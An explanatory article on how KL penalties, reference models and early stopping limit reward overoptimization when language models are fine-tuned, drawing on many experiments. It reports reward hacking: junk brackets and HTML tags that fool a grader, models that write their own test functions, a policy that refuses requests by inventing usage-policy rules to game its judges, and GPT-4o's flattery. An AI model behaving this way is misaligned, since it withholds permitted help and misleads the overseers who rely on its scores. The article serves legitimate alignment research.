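# What staying close to a reference model protects against in fine-tuning

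## Fine-tuning, reference models and the ways reward goes wrong

A large language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. It learns to do this in pretraining, on a very large body of text, and a pretrained model does little besides continue documents. Fine-tuning is the shorter training that follows and turns the model into an assistant, a summariser or a programming agent. Much of it works by increasing a numerical score, the reward, that only approximates what people want. Developers therefore use various methods to keep the model close to its starting point during this training.

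Limiting how far a model moves from its reference model may prevent a failure or only delay it, and the two cases look alike for much of training. This makes it easy to overestimate how much protection these methods give.

### From demonstrations to a reward

Fine-tuning usually begins with demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good responses. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to give those responses a high probability, using the same next-token objective as in pretraining. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) illustrates the need for supervised fine-tuning with Llama 3.1 405B, a large pretrained model from Meta. Asked to continue a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model gave the right name but then kept generating text about the governor of Florida, gambling legislation and the calendar for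 2009.

People can often recognise a good answer more easily than they can write one, so the next stage uses comparisons. The model produces two responses to the same prompt and a person picks the better. A reward model, usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, then learns to predict those picks. The standard link between numbers and picks is a logistic formula, the Bradley-Terry model, in which r(A) is the reward of response A:

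P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being picked. A gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual picks as probable as possible under this formula. Adding 5 to every reward changes no prediction, because only the differences between rewards matter.

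People's picks are noisy. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes early experiments of this kind at OpenAI, on a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. When choosing the best of four texts, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time. They agreed with their hired labellers 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another, where random guessing would give 25%. A reward model trained on such data provides a proxy reward, the score that training maximises. The true reward is what the designers want, and nobody can measure it directly. An AI judge or an automatic test can also provide the proxy. A test suite makes fewer mistakes than a reward model, but it can still pass a program that does not do its job.

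Reinforcement learning uses the proxy to train the policy, which is the model viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The policy generates responses, the proxy scores them, and an algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), shifts probability towards the ones that scored well.

If fine-tuning only maximizes reward and one response has the highest reward, the optimal policy gives that response every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and stress that it would happen even with a perfect reward. One might accept collapse in a task such as translation, where the goal is roughly a single best output, but they reply that a full distribution also carries information about the model's uncertainty. Collapse is much worse with an imperfect reward, because the highest-reward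 response may be the one that the reward model overrates most.

### Measuring distance from the reference model

The usual remedy is to compare the policy with a reference model: a frozen model, normally the checkpoint from which reinforcement learning started. The standard measure of how far the two have separated is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Write π(y) for the probability that the policy gives to a response y, and ρ(y) for the reference model's probability of the same response. Then:

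KL(π‖ρ) = the average of ln(π(y) / ρ(y)), over responses y that the policy produces

The divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Suppose the reference model does something once in 100 times and the policy does it always. The ratio of policy to reference probability is 100, so the divergence is ln 100, about 4.6 nats. Ziegler and colleagues allowed 10 nats when they trained GPT-2 to write cheerful continuations of stories, which is the divergence of a policy that always does something the reference model does once in 22,000 times.

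Because the divergence is an average, it can be small even when a few responses are very unusual. If a policy copies the reference model 99% of the time and otherwise does something the reference model would do once in a billion times, its divergence is only about 0.15 nats.

KL divergence also depends on which model's responses it is averaged over. The policy that always does the one-in-100 thing is 4.6 nats from the reference model when the average runs over the policy's responses, but infinitely far when it runs over the reference model's, because the policy never produces 99% of those. Fine-tuning normally penalises the first version, known as reverse KL, which developers can estimate by scoring the policy's own samples under both models. This penalises the policy heavily for starting to do what the reference model hardly ever did, and lightly for ceasing to do what it often did. *ARMOR*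 (2026), which tracks both directions during reinforcement learning, finds that a stronger penalty drastically reduces the reverse KL while the other direction falls much more slowly. A policy can therefore have a low reverse KL and still have lost much of what the reference model could do.

### The penalised objective and its optimum

A KL penalty subtracts the divergence from the reward, multiplied by a coefficient β (beta). Training then maximises

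average of r(y) − β · KL(π‖ρ)

A large β keeps the policy close to the reference model, and a small one lets it move further away to increase reward. Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to encourage randomness and to keep the policy in the region where the reward model is valid. The penalty was also part of the definition of their story task, because labellers judged only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and relevant.

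The objective has an exact solution. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the full derivation, which takes only a few steps.

1. Put the definition of KL divergence into the objective. It becomes the average, over the policy's responses, of r(y) − β ln(π(y) / ρ(y)).
2. Divide by −β. Maximising the old expression is the same as minimising the average of ln(π(y) / ρ(y)) − r(y)/β.
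3. Since r(y)/β equals ln exp(r(y)/β), the two terms merge into ln[π(y) / (ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β))].
4. The quantities ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) do not sum to one, so call their sum Z and divide by it. This gives a proper distribution, q(y) = ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, and the expression to minimise is now KL(π‖q) − ln Z.
5. Z does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never below zero and reaches zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore q itself:

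optimal π(y) = ρ(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability of each response by exp(reward / β), then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Rafailov and colleagues solved it for the reward and substituted the result into the logistic preference formula, where the hard-to-compute normalizing constant Z cancels. Developers can then train a policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. This method, direct preference optimization, uses the same β and reference model.

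The protection depends heavily on β. Suppose the reference model produces a worthless response once in a million times, and the proxy scores it 2 points above everything else. At β = 1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of that response by e², about 7, so it remains very rare. At β = 0.1, the multiplier is e²⁰, about 485 million, and the worthless response makes up more than 99% of the output.

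Small values of β, the weight on the penalty for moving away from the reference model, are normal. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their reward to a standard deviation of 1 on the reference model's outputs and used β = 0.1 for news summaries. At the optimum for that setting, if one response scores one standard deviation higher than another, its probability relative to the other is about 22,000 times what it was under the reference model. Policies do not necessarily reach that optimum. In a smaller test where the researchers could estimate the optimum, they found a significant gap after 2 million training samples, and longer training largely closed it. Some of the safety that people attribute to the penalty may come from ending training before the policy reaches the optimum.

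If the reference model gives a response probability zero, no reward can raise it, because the reward term multiplies the reference probability. This almost never rules out a response in practice, because the softmax, the last step of a language model, gives every token a probability above zero. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash* that every finite response the generation rules permit therefore has a probability above zero. Many of these responses are too improbable to be found with any realistic amount of sampling, but training can make them probable enough to be found. Wu and colleagues are referring to rare correct solutions, but the same applies to rare exploits.

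*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives from the optimum of the KL-penalised objective that the policy cannot collapse, since every action keeps a nonzero probability. The derivation is correct but offers little protection, because a nonzero probability can be as small as 10⁻³⁰. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers rewards that only mark answers right or wrong, and notes that a real network may be unable to represent the ideal optimum. In that case, when the penalty weight β is small, any gain in the share of right answers outweighs closeness to the reference model, and the paper predicts collapse despite the penalty.

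Current fine-tuning recipes differ in whether they include a KL penalty. Lambert's textbook still describes the penalty as part of most fine-tuning from human feedback in 2026. But his lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* lists recent recipes for AI agents that omit it, including those for the models GLM-5 and Kimi K3. He attributes this partly to automatic checks being much less prone to overoptimization than reward models.

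### The optimum as Bayesian inference

Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of the evidence and rescales the result to give an updated probability, the posterior. As Korbak and colleagues emphasise, the optimal policy has exactly this form: the reference model is the prior, exp(reward / β) acts as the likelihood, and the fine-tuned policy is the posterior. For example, if the reward is the log of the probability that a reader finds a response inoffensive, and β is 1, the optimal policy is the reference model's distribution conditioned on the reader finding the response inoffensive. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) explains that a strong penalty (large β) corresponds to a modest update, and a weak one to treating the evidence as close to certain. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof that the same identity holds for agents that act over many steps.

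The Bayesian reading explains why a policy trained with a KL penalty can stay fluent and varied. It also separates two possible failures, a bad target distribution and training that does not reach a good one. But it does not guarantee that the reward is right. Updating correctly on a faulty reward gives a faulty posterior, and Korbak and colleagues note that language models can exploit a reward model's errors. They also concede that their account offers little help in choosing settings such as β, and that it does not explain the observation that reward grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence during training.

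### Eight failures

An exploit is a behaviour that earns high proxy reward without earning true reward. Several of the failures below involve exploits, but a policy can also go wrong without one.

- Degenerate text. The output scores well and reads as nonsense. Lambert's examples include repeated text, sudden switches of language and strings of special characters.
- Overoptimization. The proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward stops rising or falls, often in perfectly fluent prose. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model does worse on fresh examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy has truly improved at the proxy, and the proxy is the wrong target.
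- Rare extreme exploits. The reference model would almost never produce these outputs, but the proxy scores them enormously high, for instance because a reward model happens to overrate some unusual token.
- Exploits the reference model already produces. GPT-2 sometimes copied sentences when it summarised, and copied sentences were accurate, so the labellers liked them. After fine-tuning by Ziegler and colleagues, the model copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news. Labellers preferred its Reddit summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time, which the researchers took as a sign of a mismatch between what they wanted and what the labellers checked.
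- Unstable updates. A step of training changes the policy so much, or rests on such stale samples, that learning breaks down. Lambert reports that in one project on agents that use a computer terminal, instability grew once episodes passed 10 turns and was absent below 5.
- Forgetting. The policy loses abilities that the new reward does not measure.
- Lost safety training. Further fine-tuning wears away refusals and other safeguards from an earlier stage, sometimes when the new data have nothing to do with safety.
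- Loss of variety. The policy settles on a few ways of answering. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure to the practice of maximising average reward, which a KL penalty opposes without removing. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that the penalty does preserve some of the original variety, at a cost in training accuracy.

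### Preventing and delaying

A limit prevents a failure if no amount of further training at the same setting can produce it, and only delays the failure if enough training eventually does. We can apply this test to a KL penalty by looking at the optimum, which is the policy that endless training at a given β would reach if the network could represent it. If a failure is common at the optimum, the penalty can only delay it.

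*PrAg-PO* (2026) found that a larger KL coefficient (β) delayed the collapse of training in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, but accuracy was substantially lower than with the paper's own method, which varies the prompts. Any judgement of a limit on drift from the reference model should count lost performance, because an enormous β would prevent nearly every harmful change by keeping the model from changing.

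Developers use five main limits, which act at different points. KL penalties penalise the total distance between the policy and the reference model. PPO clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability far in one update. Probability clamping keeps the preference labels used to train a reward model away from certainty. Quantilization samples at random from the reference model's better responses instead of taking the top one. Early stopping ends the run before the policy has fully maximised the proxy.

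## A KL penalty tested against a known true reward

Of the five limits, the KL penalty has the longest record in language-model training. Jaques and colleagues used one in 2017 to fine-tune models that wrote melodies. Ziegler and colleagues applied it to GPT-2 in 2019, and Stiennon and colleagues used it in 2020 to train models that summarised Reddit posts. When the reward model is learned, the penalty is meant to keep the policy near text that the reward model can score reliably. Lambert notes that researchers have tried many other restraints and dropped them by the next generation of models, but the KL distance has remained the main one.

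Without any restraint, a model's text can degrade quickly during training. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems and used a 1.5-billion-parameter model to grade its answers. Although the grader had access to the correct solution, the trained model learned to fill its answers with unnecessary brackets and invented HTML tags, which caused grading errors. The grades rose sharply, while the share of correct answers peaked early in training.

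Junk of this kind is easy to spot, but overoptimization in fluent prose is much harder to see. A proper test of the penalty has to measure the true reward throughout training, and paying people to do that would be very expensive.

### A reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense by using a large reward model in place of people. They took a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following project, and defined its score as the true reward, which they call the gold reward.

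1. A policy of 1.2 billion parameters, already fine-tuned on human demonstrations, wrote pairs of responses to a broad range of instructions.
2. The gold model labelled 100,000 of these pairs, always marking the response with the higher gold score as the preferred one. The researchers kept 10% of the pairs for validation.
3. They trained proxy reward models on the labels, in sizes from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.
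4. PPO trained the policy to maximise a proxy's score. The gold model scored the policy's responses along the way, but those scores played no part in training.

The researchers shifted all scores so that the starting policy's average score was zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. They set the KL penalty to zero in every run except those designed to test it.

This design leaves out errors in the labels. The gold model's labels always agree with the gold reward, so a proxy can only go wrong because of its limited size and data. In ordinary training, labels can also be wrong about what people want, for instance when labellers prefer an answer that only looks right. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work.

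### The curve and its peak

The proxy reward went on rising as the policy moved away from its starting point. The gold reward rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues tried several formulas for the gold reward and settled on this one for reinforcement learning:

R(d) = d · (α − β_RL · ln d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy

The constants α and β_RL come from fitting the formula to the results. Roughly, α describes how much true improvement the policy gets per unit of distance, and β_RL describes how fast that improvement fades. β_RL is unrelated to β, the coefficient of the KL penalty, which was zero in the runs behind this formula.

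The peak follows from a little calculus. The slope of R is α − β_RL · ln d − β_RL. Setting it to zero gives

ln d = α / β_RL − 1

At that distance the bracket in the formula equals β_RL, so the highest gold reward is β_RL · d. The gold reward falls back to zero, the starting policy's level, when ln d = α / β_RL. This is e times as far as the peak, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. A policy that drifts further has a lower gold reward than it had before reinforcement learning began, and the formula sets no lower limit on that reward.

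For example, with invented values of 1 for α and 0.5 for β_RL, the gold reward peaks at 1.36 when the KL divergence is 7.4 nats, then falls to 0.82 by 30 nats and to zero by 55. Lowering β_RL to 0.4 moves the peak to 20 nats and raises it to 1.79.

A larger reward model produces that second change. In the reinforcement learning runs, Gao and colleagues could use a single value of α for proxies of every size, while β_RL shrank smoothly as the proxies grew. More labels also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference to the gold reward. They compared only two policy sizes. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but it did not overoptimise sooner, since its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

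The formula probably fails when d is very small, because its slope is infinite at d = 0. It also applies only to reinforcement learning. Best-of-n sampling, which keeps the response with the highest proxy reward out of n, follows a different curve and uses far less KL for the same gain.

It is not obvious why the gold reward should fall at all, instead of just levelling off. Suppose the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed around zero. Among responses with proxy score x, the average true reward is then

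x · Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, half of every gain in proxy reward is real, so true reward always rises with proxy reward. Something else must cause the observed fall. Gao and colleagues mostly attribute it to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model will keep rewarding length far past the point where it helps. Noise that violates the calculation's assumptions, such as heavy-tailed error, could also cause a fall.

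This diagnosis suggests collecting new comparisons as the policy moves. Gao and colleagues apply their formula to training in k rounds, each covering a distance of d/k with a freshly trained reward model. Summing the formula over the rounds gives d · (α − β_RL · ln d + β_RL · ln k), so the peak is k times as far out and k times as high as with a single round. They warn that this can hold only up to some number of rounds. It also assumes that α and β_RL stay the same from round to round, which they did not test.

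### What changing the penalty did

The runs testing the penalty used a policy and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each, and differed only in the penalty coefficient. Without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, but it levelled off with the larger penalties.

Gao and colleagues then plotted the gold reward against the KL divergence and found that the runs lay on the same curve, so policies at the same divergence had the same gold reward whichever penalty they had trained under. The penalty's only effect on the gold reward was to make it settle earlier, which they describe as akin to early stopping. The penalty also raised the proxy reward at any given divergence. This widened the gap between proxy and gold reward, so they left the penalty out of all their other runs.

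If this result is general, a KL penalty only sets where on a fixed curve the policy settles, and does not make the movement along it any safer. With the invented numbers above, a coefficient that lets the policy settle at 5 nats prevents overoptimization, because the gold reward stays at 1.34, just short of its peak, however long training lasts. A weaker coefficient that lets the policy settle at 30 nats only delays overoptimization. The two runs look alike up to 5 nats, and the proxy reward does not show which side of the peak the policy will settle on. Finding out requires measuring true reward, and anyone with that measurement could also have stopped an unpenalised run at 5 nats.

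*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the same point theoretically. For a suitable coefficient, training with a KL penalty is equivalent to maximising the proxy inside a region around the reference model. Shrinking the region limits the damage a bad proxy can do, but the policy still maximises that proxy. The paper calls the penalty "a last-resort hedge" and argues for correcting the reward instead.

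The theory also explains the wider gap. The policy that solves the penalised problem has the highest proxy reward of all policies at the same distance from the reference model. A run without a penalty follows whatever path the training algorithm takes, so its proxy reward at that distance will usually be somewhat lower.

The two procedures learn different policies, even if they end with equal gold reward, because the penalised policy earns more proxy reward at the same KL divergence. The gold model scores the two policies' responses equally, but another measure of quality might not. The gold rewards should also stop being equal as the proxy improves. A very large proxy trained on plenty of data would give nearly the same scores as the gold model, so extra proxy reward at the same KL divergence would have to bring extra gold reward. One possible explanation for the result is that penalised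 runs need more steps to reach the same KL divergence and the extra steps exploit the proxy further, but this is a guess.

Gao and colleagues mostly used default settings for PPO, and they report some evidence that their finding about the penalty could be particularly sensitive to such settings. PPO itself also slows drift from the reference model, so even their runs with a penalty of zero had some restraint.

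### The same rise and fall in direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no separate reward model to exploit, and the reference model is part of its loss function. For a preferred response A and a rejected response B, the loss depends on a single quantity:

m = β · [ln(π(A) / ρ(A)) − ln(π(B) / ρ(B))]

β is again the penalty coefficient, π is the policy and ρ is the reference model. DPO's loss is −ln of the logistic function of m, so it falls as the policy's preference for A over B grows relative to the reference model's.

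Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on summarizing Reddit posts. They used Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven values of β. As the true reward, they used GPT-4's judgments of whether each summary was better than the human-written one in the dataset.

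With all three methods, the win rate followed the familiar pattern of rising and then falling as weaker constraints allowed more KL divergence. Under weak constraints, the 6.9-billion-parameter models usually performed best after training on only a quarter of the data, then got worse as they moved further from the reference model. The smallest model drifted furthest and declined almost at once. Gao's formula fitted the win rates surprisingly well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, although a quadratic in d fitted about equally well.

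The ordinary training statistics gave no useful warning. For DPO and SLiC, the policy's accuracy at telling preferred from rejected responses had little or no relation to its win rate, and the loss predicted win rate no better. Correcting for the methods' known tendency towards long answers did not remove the hump in win rate.

β restrains the policy so weakly here partly because DPO's loss keeps falling as m grows. When the comparisons do not conflict, moving the policy further from the reference model can therefore always lower the loss. IPO replaces this loss with (m − 1)², which is lowest when m is exactly 1. In the experiments, IPO stayed closer to the reference model than DPO at the same β and was less prone to overoptimization, showing little or none at 6.9 billion parameters.

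The second is that the loss depends only on responses in the dataset. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with one prompt and three possible responses. The dataset compares the first two responses twice, with opposite preferences. If the reference model gives those two equal probability, the loss is lowest whenever the policy does too. The policy can do this by splitting its output evenly between them, or by giving almost all its probability to the third response, which nobody has judged, and splitting the rest evenly. In a small simulated task with a single comparison, all three methods shifted substantial probability to sequences outside the data, while the sequences in the data became less likely.

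An explicit KL penalty does not have this second gap, because developers compute it on the policy's own responses. If the policy moved its output to the third response, the penalty would increase. DPO is derived from the solution to the KL-penalised problem, but with limited data it loses part of the restraint the penalty was meant to provide.

### Newer tests of the penalty

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 support Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty does not stop the true reward from falling unless it keeps the policy close to its starting point. Their other finding, that a penalty is no better than stopping early, does not hold in every setting.

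In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) repeated the gold-model design with newer models. Their gold reward model had 8 billion parameters, the proxies had 774 million to 2.7 billion, and the policy was Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model. They tried several penalty coefficients, and the gold reward rose consistently only while the policy was near its starting point.

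They argue that KL divergence is the wrong measure because it shows how far a policy has moved, but not whether the reward model is still reliable on the text the policy now produces. To measure that directly, they trained the reward model to predict the next token in its own training data as well as a score. A response counts as unsupported if it contains a token to which the reward model assigns almost no probability. In three runs of ordinary PPO, the proxy agreed with the gold model on 72% to 76% of comparisons between supported responses and the starting policy's. For unsupported responses it agreed on 58% to 62%, where guessing would give 50%. Unsupported responses also became more common during training.

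Dai and colleagues' method, behavior-supported policy optimization, assigns a very low value to every unsupported token in the estimates that guide training and leaves the values of other tokens unchanged. In practice, a token is unsupported if its predicted probability is below 1 in 10,000. With this method, the gold reward kept rising at KL divergences where it had already declined in runs with a KL penalty. They also prove that an idealised version of the method converges to the best policy that uses only supported tokens. Such a policy would avoid exploits that depend on text unlike the reward model's training data, which are one cause of overoptimization. But the proxy was still wrong about a quarter of the time on supported responses, and the proof doesn't address those errors.

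In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a much stronger stand-in for the true reward, the 120-billion-parameter model gpt-oss-120b. They trained smaller judge models to imitate its scores, then trained policies against those judges. When the judges scored without reasoning first, the policies' scores from the judges kept rising while their scores from gpt-oss-120b began to fall. The researchers trained without a KL penalty by default because they had not seen one improve performance.

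Ackermann and colleagues provide the best evidence that a KL penalty does more than choose a stopping point. They trained models to follow instructions using a reward model built from the preferences of GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, and then had GPT-4.1 nano compare the trained models' responses with reference answers. Every run used early stopping, based on its win rate on the training prompts. If the penalty only chose a stopping point, runs with and without it should have done about equally well.

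| Policy size | Win rate before reinforcement learning | No penalty, stopped early | Tuned KL penalty, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% |
| 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% |
| 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% |

Runs with the penalty did better at all three sizes, but the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. For the two smaller models, the researchers tried five penalty coefficients and kept the best, while runs without a penalty had no coefficient to tune. When they repeated the whole process for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, including training its reward model, the penalised policy's win rate ranged from 25.1% to 38.5%, a wider spread than any gap in the table between runs with and without a penalty. Still, three differences in the same direction would be unlikely if the two methods were strictly equivalent.

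A second result from Ackermann and colleagues more directly contradicts the idea that true reward depends only on distance. On a summarising task with a gold reward model, they periodically replaced the reference model with the current policy. The resulting policies had higher gold reward at a given KL divergence from the starting model than any fixed-reference penalty achieved, so how a policy reached that distance evidently mattered.

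These studies may disagree because their training algorithms differ. Gao and colleagues and Dai and colleagues used PPO, and Liu and colleagues used a related method with the same clipping rule, which restrains each update with or without a KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues made only one update per batch of responses, so clipping had no effect and the KL penalty was the main restraint. Perhaps a penalty helps most when little else restrains the policy. This remains speculation because the studies also differ in tasks, model sizes and judges.

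The effect of a KL penalty also depends on the quality of the reward, with the most benefit when the proxy is bad and the most harm when it is good. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) compares an ordinary reward model with one fine-tuned by the paper's method to give low scores to unfamiliar responses. With the ordinary model, policies trained with a KL penalty did much better than policies trained without one. With the pessimistic model, the penalty made policies worse. Ackermann and colleagues saw a similar reversal in mathematics. When an automatic check of the answer supplied the reward, a KL penalty lowered the 0.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2%. When the unreliable 1.5-billion-parameter grader supplied it, a policy of the same size as the grader started at 37.5% and ended at 1.9% without a penalty and 55.5% with one.

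The large gains in these comparisons do not by themselves contradict the 2022 result. A run without a penalty may have passed through a good checkpoint before it collapsed, and the 1.9% policy could come from such a run. Only a comparison in which both runs stop at a good checkpoint can separate the two explanations, so the instruction-following results are stronger evidence than the more dramatic mathematics results.

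*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) gives little support for the idea that developers can find a safe amount of KL divergence and reuse it. The paper studies training that rewards randomness in the policy's output instead of closeness to a reference model. The KL divergence from the starting model grew steadily in Pythia models of 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters without an immediate collapse, but similar amounts of divergence came with severe overoptimization in the 2.8-billion-parameter model. With a KL penalty, the 6.9-billion-parameter model remained stable and diverged only slightly from its starting point.

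A very strong penalty can also discourage useful changes. *ARMOR* restarts training from the best checkpoint of an earlier run, just where overoptimization had begun to appear, and uses that checkpoint as the new reference model. Moderate penalties still let the policy collapse onto shortcuts that the reference model already used some of the time. A coefficient of 1.0 penalised every departure from the reference model, including useful ones.

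Ackermann and colleagues propose gradient regularization as an alternative to the KL penalty. It drops the reference model and steers training towards policies whose proxy reward would hardly change if their parameters changed slightly. The idea is that exploits often sit on narrow spikes of the proxy reward. In the instruction-following test above, this method reached win rates of 18.5%, 29.2% and 59.2%, higher than the KL penalty at every size. They acknowledge that it could favour an exploit on a broad plateau, though they did not see this happen.

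### When the policy fools the gold model

All these experiments rely on the gold model, and Liu and colleagues found a case where it was unreliable. When they trained policies against judges that reasoned before giving a score, scores from the gold model, gpt-oss-120b, rose to very high levels instead of falling. By the usual standard, this would mean that overoptimization had gone away.

When the researchers read the responses, they found that a policy built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had learned to refuse requests by claiming that they broke the usage policy. It made up a rule to fit the particular request and added its own assessment that the refusal was appropriate. Both the judge used in training and gpt-oss-120b gave these refusals high marks, even though the researchers had added an instruction to the scoring prompt to guard against such tricks. A plot of proxy reward against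 gold reward would therefore not have revealed the problem. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge in the public benchmark Arena-Hard, where the policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time in creative writing.

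## Stopping training early, with and without a guarantee

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty can act much like early stopping, so developers could often stop training early instead, or go back to an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy). Neither option changes the training algorithm, but it is hard to find a signal that shows when the true reward has peaked.

### Choosing a checkpoint

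The most direct way to decide when to stop is to collect fresh human ratings at intervals during training and stop when they fall. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) calls this simple but expensive. It can catch responses that the reward model overrates and people dislike, but it misses those that the raters overrate too. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model extremely sycophantic. When a user claimed to feel like a god and a prophet, it called this "incredibly powerful". Lambert's textbook chapter *Over Optimization* explains that preference data can reinforce such flattery by giving too much weight to being supportive. Ratings from people with the same preferences could keep rising as the flattery got worse.

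A held-out judge, meaning one not used to train the policy, needs fewer resources. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues split their preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They trained a policy against one and scored it with the other. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first stopped carrying over to the second. This comparison reveals errors that only one of the reward models makes. If the labels are wrong in some consistent way, both scores will rise together and the comparison won't reveal the error.

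KL divergence from the reference model can be measured without a judge. Lambert says that researchers follow it closely during training and a very large value can indicate a bug or a broken model. But a threshold that worked for one run may be wrong for the next.

*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of stopping rule in a simulation of a shared computing cluster. In 60% of the simulated reinforcement learning runs, the score on a separate evaluation peaked and then fell. In the rest, it kept improving.

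| When to stop | Overoptimised runs stopped | Healthy runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| After two falls in a row in the evaluation score | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| At a fixed point in training | 100% | 64.5% |
| When the training loss levels off | 38.3% | 24.7% |

The training loss was a poor guide because it levelled off at about the same point in both kinds of run. The first rule saved 24% of the planned computing with evaluations after every 5% of a run, but less than 1% with evaluations after every 30%. However, the first rule was accurate partly because Zhang and colleagues simulated overoptimization as a fall in the evaluation score. Their simulation doesn't test what happens when the evaluation is also wrong.

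Experiments on real models confirm that a fixed stopping step is unreliable. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 reinforcement learning runs on programming problems with a known loophole. In one version, the model could write the function that tested its own code. They defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the responses used the loophole. Onset varied a lot between repeated runs with identical settings. When they used five runs to predict the median onset in five more runs of the same kind, the prediction was off by 23.5% on average. A simulator fitted to ten runs of a smaller model reduced the error to 11.3%. They also could not predict onset from how often the starting model used the loophole, since models that used it more often before training sometimes took longer to reach onset.

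Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to choose the order of the training problems. With these orders, onset came 96.6% later on average than with four standard ones, and accuracy before onset was slightly higher. This leaves more time for useful training but does not remove the loophole. Half of the responses are already exploits at onset, so a developer would want to stop well before then. The method also covers only exploits that an automatic detector can recognise.

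### A stopping rule with a proof

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule that requires only an upper limit on how far the proxy is from the true reward, so it can be used without measuring the true reward during training.

They consider an agent in a world with a finite number of states and actions, such as a robot moving around a grid. The occupancy measure of a policy is a list with one number for every pair of state and action. The number is how often the policy takes that action in that state, with later steps counting for less:

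η(s, a) = the sum over all steps t of γᵗ · P(the policy is in state s and takes action a at step t)

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Multiplying each entry in the list by the reward for that action in that state and adding up the results gives the policy's expected total reward.

Each policy is then a point in a space with one dimension per entry, and each reward is an arrow pointing in the direction in which it increases fastest. The possible policies fill a solid shape with flat faces. A policy reaches a face when it stops taking some action in some state entirely, because the frequency of an action cannot fall below zero.

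The angle θ between the proxy's arrow and the true reward's arrow measures how wrong the proxy is. Karwowski and colleagues measure it after removing the part of each reward that no choice of policy can affect. If θ is zero, the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. If it is below 90°, moving straight along the proxy's arrow also increases the true reward.

Training can start out in this direction, but the policy eventually reaches a face of the shape. It then has to move along the face, in whichever direction still increases the proxy fastest. The true reward may start to fall in that direction while the proxy keeps rising. Each new face turns the path further from the proxy's arrow, so the true reward becomes more likely to fall as training continues.

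The rule is to stop before the first step for which

(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin θ · (size of the proxy reward)

The distance is the straight-line distance between the occupancy measures of the policies before and after the step, and the size of the proxy reward is its length as a vector. The paper's pseudocode appears to reverse this inequality, since it continues training only while the gain is small, but the inequality is correct in the theorem and its corollary.

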